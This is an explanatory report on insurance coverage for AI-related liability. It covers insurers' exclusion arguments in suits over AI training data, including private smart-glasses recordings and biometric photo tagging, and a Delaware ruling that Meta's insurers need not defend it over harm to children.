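As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a liability policy covers a claim over training an AI model on copyrighted works, or over the conduct of an AI agent. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that D&O and E&O policies will produce some of the early disputes. Saxe Doernberger & Vita's *Beyond Privacy and Regulation* lists how courts should handle a chain of companies with different insurers as an open question.

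In at least one pending suit about training data, a Travelers insurer told a California federal court in July 2026 that it owed no cover to a data annotation company, a firm whose workers label data for AI developers. *Data Co. Not Covered In Meta Glasses Privacy Suit, Court Told* (Patti, 2026) reports that the company is accused of using private recordings from Meta's smart glasses to train AI models. Travelers relies on an exclusion for wrongfully collecting protected personal information. The company is probably Samasource. The complaint in *Stearns v. Meta Platforms* (2026), a class action in the same state, names Samasource as a defendant alongside Meta and the eyewear maker Luxottica. The court does not appear to have ruled on the cover.

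Travelers has won a similar argument in Illinois. A summer-camp software company that used facial recognition to tag children in photographs faced a proposed class action under the state's biometric privacy law. In September 2025 a federal court held that an exclusion for "access or disclosure of confidential or personal information" removed the cover, according to Bloomberg Law's *Travelers Units Freed of Privacy Litigation Costs in Camp Case* (2025). Developers with undocumented personal data could lose cover in the same way, but the ruling would not help an insurer refuse a claim by an author whose novel was copied.

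Husch Blackwell's *Insurers Not Obligated to Defend Meta in Youth Social Media Lawsuits* (2026) explains that on February 27, 2026, the judge in the Delaware case ruled that Meta's insurers need not defend it over harm to children, and refused Meta's request to pause or dismiss the case. The ruling concerns the design of social media, not AI training or agents. Barnes & Thornburg note that it did not decide whether the insurers must pay any eventual judgments, but the duty to pay is usually narrower than the duty to defend, so Meta has little reason to expect payment. A chatbot maker that lost its general liability cover on the same reasoning might not be covered by its E&O policy either, because standard E&O policies often exclude bodily injury and define it to include emotional distress.
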